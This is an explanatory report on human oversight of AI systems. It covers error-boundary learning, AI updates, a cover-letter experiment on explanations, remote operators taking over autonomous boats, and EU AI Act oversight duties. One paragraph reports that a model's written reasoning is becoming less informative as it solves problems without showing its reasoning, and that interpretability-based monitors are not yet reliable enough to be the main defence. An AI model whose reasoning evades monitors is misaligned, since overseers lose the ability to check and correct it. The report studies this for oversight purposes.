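Bansal and colleagues used an online game to test how people learn an AI's error boundary. Workers saw objects on an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin judged whether each was defective. They could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or override it for no gain or loss. Accepting therefore paid off only where Marvin was right more than 80% of the time. The experimenters generated the correct answers at random, so workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves and could learn only in which cases Marvin was wrong.

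One worker played a version in which Marvin failed on every small circle. She first learned to override it on small red circles but lost money on small blue ones. She learned the blue case separately, made another mistake on a red one, and only then realized that the same rule covered both colors. Most of her wrong decisions came in the first 45 rounds.

Workers generally improved with practice. They scored higher when one pair of features, such as red and square, described all of Marvin's errors than when it took two pairs. Scores also tended to be lower when the objects had more visible features. The researchers concluded that an AI with simple, consistent errors can be a better partner than a slightly more accurate one whose errors follow no clear pattern.

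The game made learning easier than most jobs do, because workers found out after every round whether they had chosen well. A doctor may wait months to find out, or never know. The researchers hired 25 workers for each condition and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless ones, which may also have removed people who tried and failed to learn the pattern. More recently, *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human factors conference paper, notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI error.

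### When an update breaks the mental model

A software update can make an operator's correct mental model wrong. In a second paper from 2019, Gagan Bansal and his co-workers showed that an update can make an AI more accurate overall while adding errors in cases where it used to be right and users had learned to trust it.

The payoffs from the assembly-line game show how much this can matter. Suppose that Marvin is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and that a worker knows exactly which ones. The worker accepts those 800 answers, overrides the rest and earns 800 × 4 cents, or $32. An update then raises Marvin's accuracy to 85%. It corrects 110 of the old errors but introduces 60 new ones among the cases the worker trusts. If the worker carries on as before, the earnings are

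*740 × 4 − 60 × 16 = 2,000 cents*

or $20. Marvin has improved by five percentage points, and the worker's earnings have fallen by more than a third.

The remedy in the 2019 paper was to penalise such new errors during training, so that the updated AI stays compatible with what users have learned. A developer can also run the old and new versions on the same cases and tell users which kinds the new version handles worse. Neither method is easy to apply to a general-purpose language model, because its users bring it far more kinds of cases than anyone can test.

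### Does explaining how the AI works help?

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people supervise an AI better if they know how it works. Forty-eight people with little experience of AI writing tools each had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter. When they pressed a key, a language model offered up to five ways to continue the text. The experimenters had the software put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions.

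Half of the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the assistant produced and filtered its suggestions. Those who watched the longer video caught fewer mistakes, although the researchers had expected them to catch more.

| | Told how to use it | Also told how it works |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a test about the assistant, out of 7 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
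| Share of accepted suggestions that contained a planted mistake | 15% | 23% |
| Accepted suggestions with a mistake, per 1,000 words | 6 | 11 |
| Rated ease of use, out of 5 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

The better-informed group's finished letters also contained more errors, although raters found them just as relevant, clear and appropriate in tone. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the assistant may have made people trust it too much.

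This is a reason for caution about explanations, but it does not prove that they do harm. The researchers' pilot study with eight people found the opposite pattern: the rate of faulty suggestions was 11% among those who knew how the assistant worked and 22% among the others. In the main experiment, two-thirds of the group with the short video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the other group. When the researchers adjusted for native language, the difference in mistakes per 1,000 words was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.073). Both groups also checked the suggestions to some extent, since choosing at random would have meant accepting mistakes about 40% of the time.

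The result can be reconciled with the earlier experiments. Knowing how the *Star Trek* control panel was connected helped people infer the next step, but people can't spot a misspelt word from knowing that a language model continues the last sentence. The explanation failed the disclosure test from the section on manuals because it didn't lead to a better action than reading the suggestion carefully. A warning that two in five suggestions contained a mistake might well have passed, but the experiment didn't include one.

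### Supervising a boat from the shore

Autonomous ships are a closer comparison with the cockpit because their automation acts without waiting for approval. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025), which reviews 100 studies of these ships, describes two possible roles for the remote operator. The operator either watches the ship's information and decides whether to take over, or stands by until the system asks for help.

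Operators on standby need time to take over. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that taking over an inland vessel can require more than 20 seconds even in a simple scenario, compared with two to four seconds for a driver's first response. On merchant ships it may take minutes. In another experiment, operators did worse with three vessels than with one, and whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond affected how well they took over.

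Christensen and colleagues used a vision-language model, an AI that works with images and text, to keep a boat safe during that gap. The model receives a camera image with up to 15 numbered paths drawn on the water. It then chooses a path or has the boat hold its position, and writes a short reason. The approach follows a draft code from the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. The code requires that an operator be able to override automatic navigation at all times.

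In a Norwegian harbour, five people took over a five-metre boat from a control station on shore. A flag on a buoy warned that divers might be in the water. An experimenter raised the alert by hand, and the model took about 30 seconds to respond. All five then took control and brought the boat safely to a dock.

Several operators did not fully understand whether the automation was steering the boat or only suggesting a course. This ordinary mode confusion had little to do with the neural network. Operators also found the model's explanation too long to read while acting, and those who watched the camera view often missed information on the map. They asked for the path and the hazard to appear in the camera view.

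This study tested five people in one scenario, and three of them had never driven a boat. The participants didn't have to notice the problem or decide whether to intervene, because the experimenters had told them to take over and brought them to the controls once the boat was already avoiding the flag. The study is useful for finding faults in a display, but it can't show how often operators would succeed.

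The joystick override deserves a closer look. Let *m* be the automation's steering command and *h* the operator's. The boat receives

*command = (1 − a) × m + (0.5 + 0.5a) × h*

where *a* rises from 0 to 1 over a set time while the operator keeps pushing. Suppose the operator pushes exactly as hard as the automation, in the opposite direction. The result is *m* × (0.5 − 1.5*a*), so the boat still receives a command in the automation's direction until *a* reaches one-third. If the full transition takes three seconds, that is one second. A harder push shortens the delay. The automation's share also returns gradually after the operator lets go, much as cruise control resumes when a driver releases the accelerator. An operator who expects the joystick to switch the automation off would be wrong on both counts, and the maker could correct this with two sentences and a practice run.

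### Can the operator believe the stated reason?

Christensen and colleagues also tested models on 40 pictures of harbour scenes. The model that chose paths best scored 0.85 out of 1 for describing the hazard, its meaning and a sensible response. Yet in only 68% of the scenes did it choose a path that most human raters accepted. Always holding position would have been acceptable in 45%. The description and path scores use different scales, but the researchers concluded that choosing a safe path was considerably harder for the models than describing one.

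Some models gave sensible advice, such as slowing down and keeping clear, without recognising the hazard, so an operator can't tell from the advice whether the model has detected the diver's flag. The model used on the boat averaged 0.97 on pictures of fires but only 0.59 on diver's flags. Newer models would probably do better, but an operator would still need to check the camera view for the flag, independently of the model's output.

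Researchers are trying to get better evidence from inside the models. A team at the AI company Anthropic that studies what happens within neural networks has moved away from trying to understand models completely and towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier.

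Anthropic made this change partly because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving feasible, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that do this, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Other tools are at an earlier stage. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a better way to read the concepts a model represents partway through its computation, and ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

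These tools mainly help developers investigate their models. Nobody has yet shown that such a readout would help a ship's operator or a doctor make better override decisions. The mixed results for transparency in conventional automation are a reason to test for this benefit before relying on it.

### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 13 covers the information a provider must give to the organisations that use its system. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as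 medical devices. Aircraft, cars and ships' equipment mostly remain under their own safety laws, so the two articles don't directly govern most of the systems described so far.

The table compares the articles with the five-item list from the first section.

| What the operator needs to know | What Articles 13 and 14 require | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| What the system is doing now | People can monitor it and detect anomalies and unexpected performance | Whether a display must show the current mode |
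| From which inputs, and towards which target | Instructions state the intended purpose and, where appropriate, the input data it needs | Which inputs led to a particular output |
| What it will do next | Instructions give its accuracy, foreseeable conditions that affect it, and changes planned in advance | How to predict an individual case |
| How it will respond to the operator's action | People can disregard, override or reverse its output | Whether it will resume or work against them afterwards |
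| How to stop it, and what else stops with it | People can halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure | Which other functions stop too |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers the general facts that belong in a manual fairly well, but it is weaker on what an operator needs to know during an override. It gives people the ability to override a system, but the Nagoya crew also had that ability and did not know that the autopilot was moving the stabilizer against them. A regulator could reasonably argue that overseeing a system "effectively" requires such knowledge. This requirement is not explicit in the text, so much will depend on technical standards and on how strictly regulators interpret "effectively".

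Article 14 also requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The five-item list does not include this. The cover-letter experiment suggests why even people who understand the system well might need this awareness. But every participant noticed that the assistant made mistakes, and many still accepted some of them, so a general warning is unlikely to be enough.
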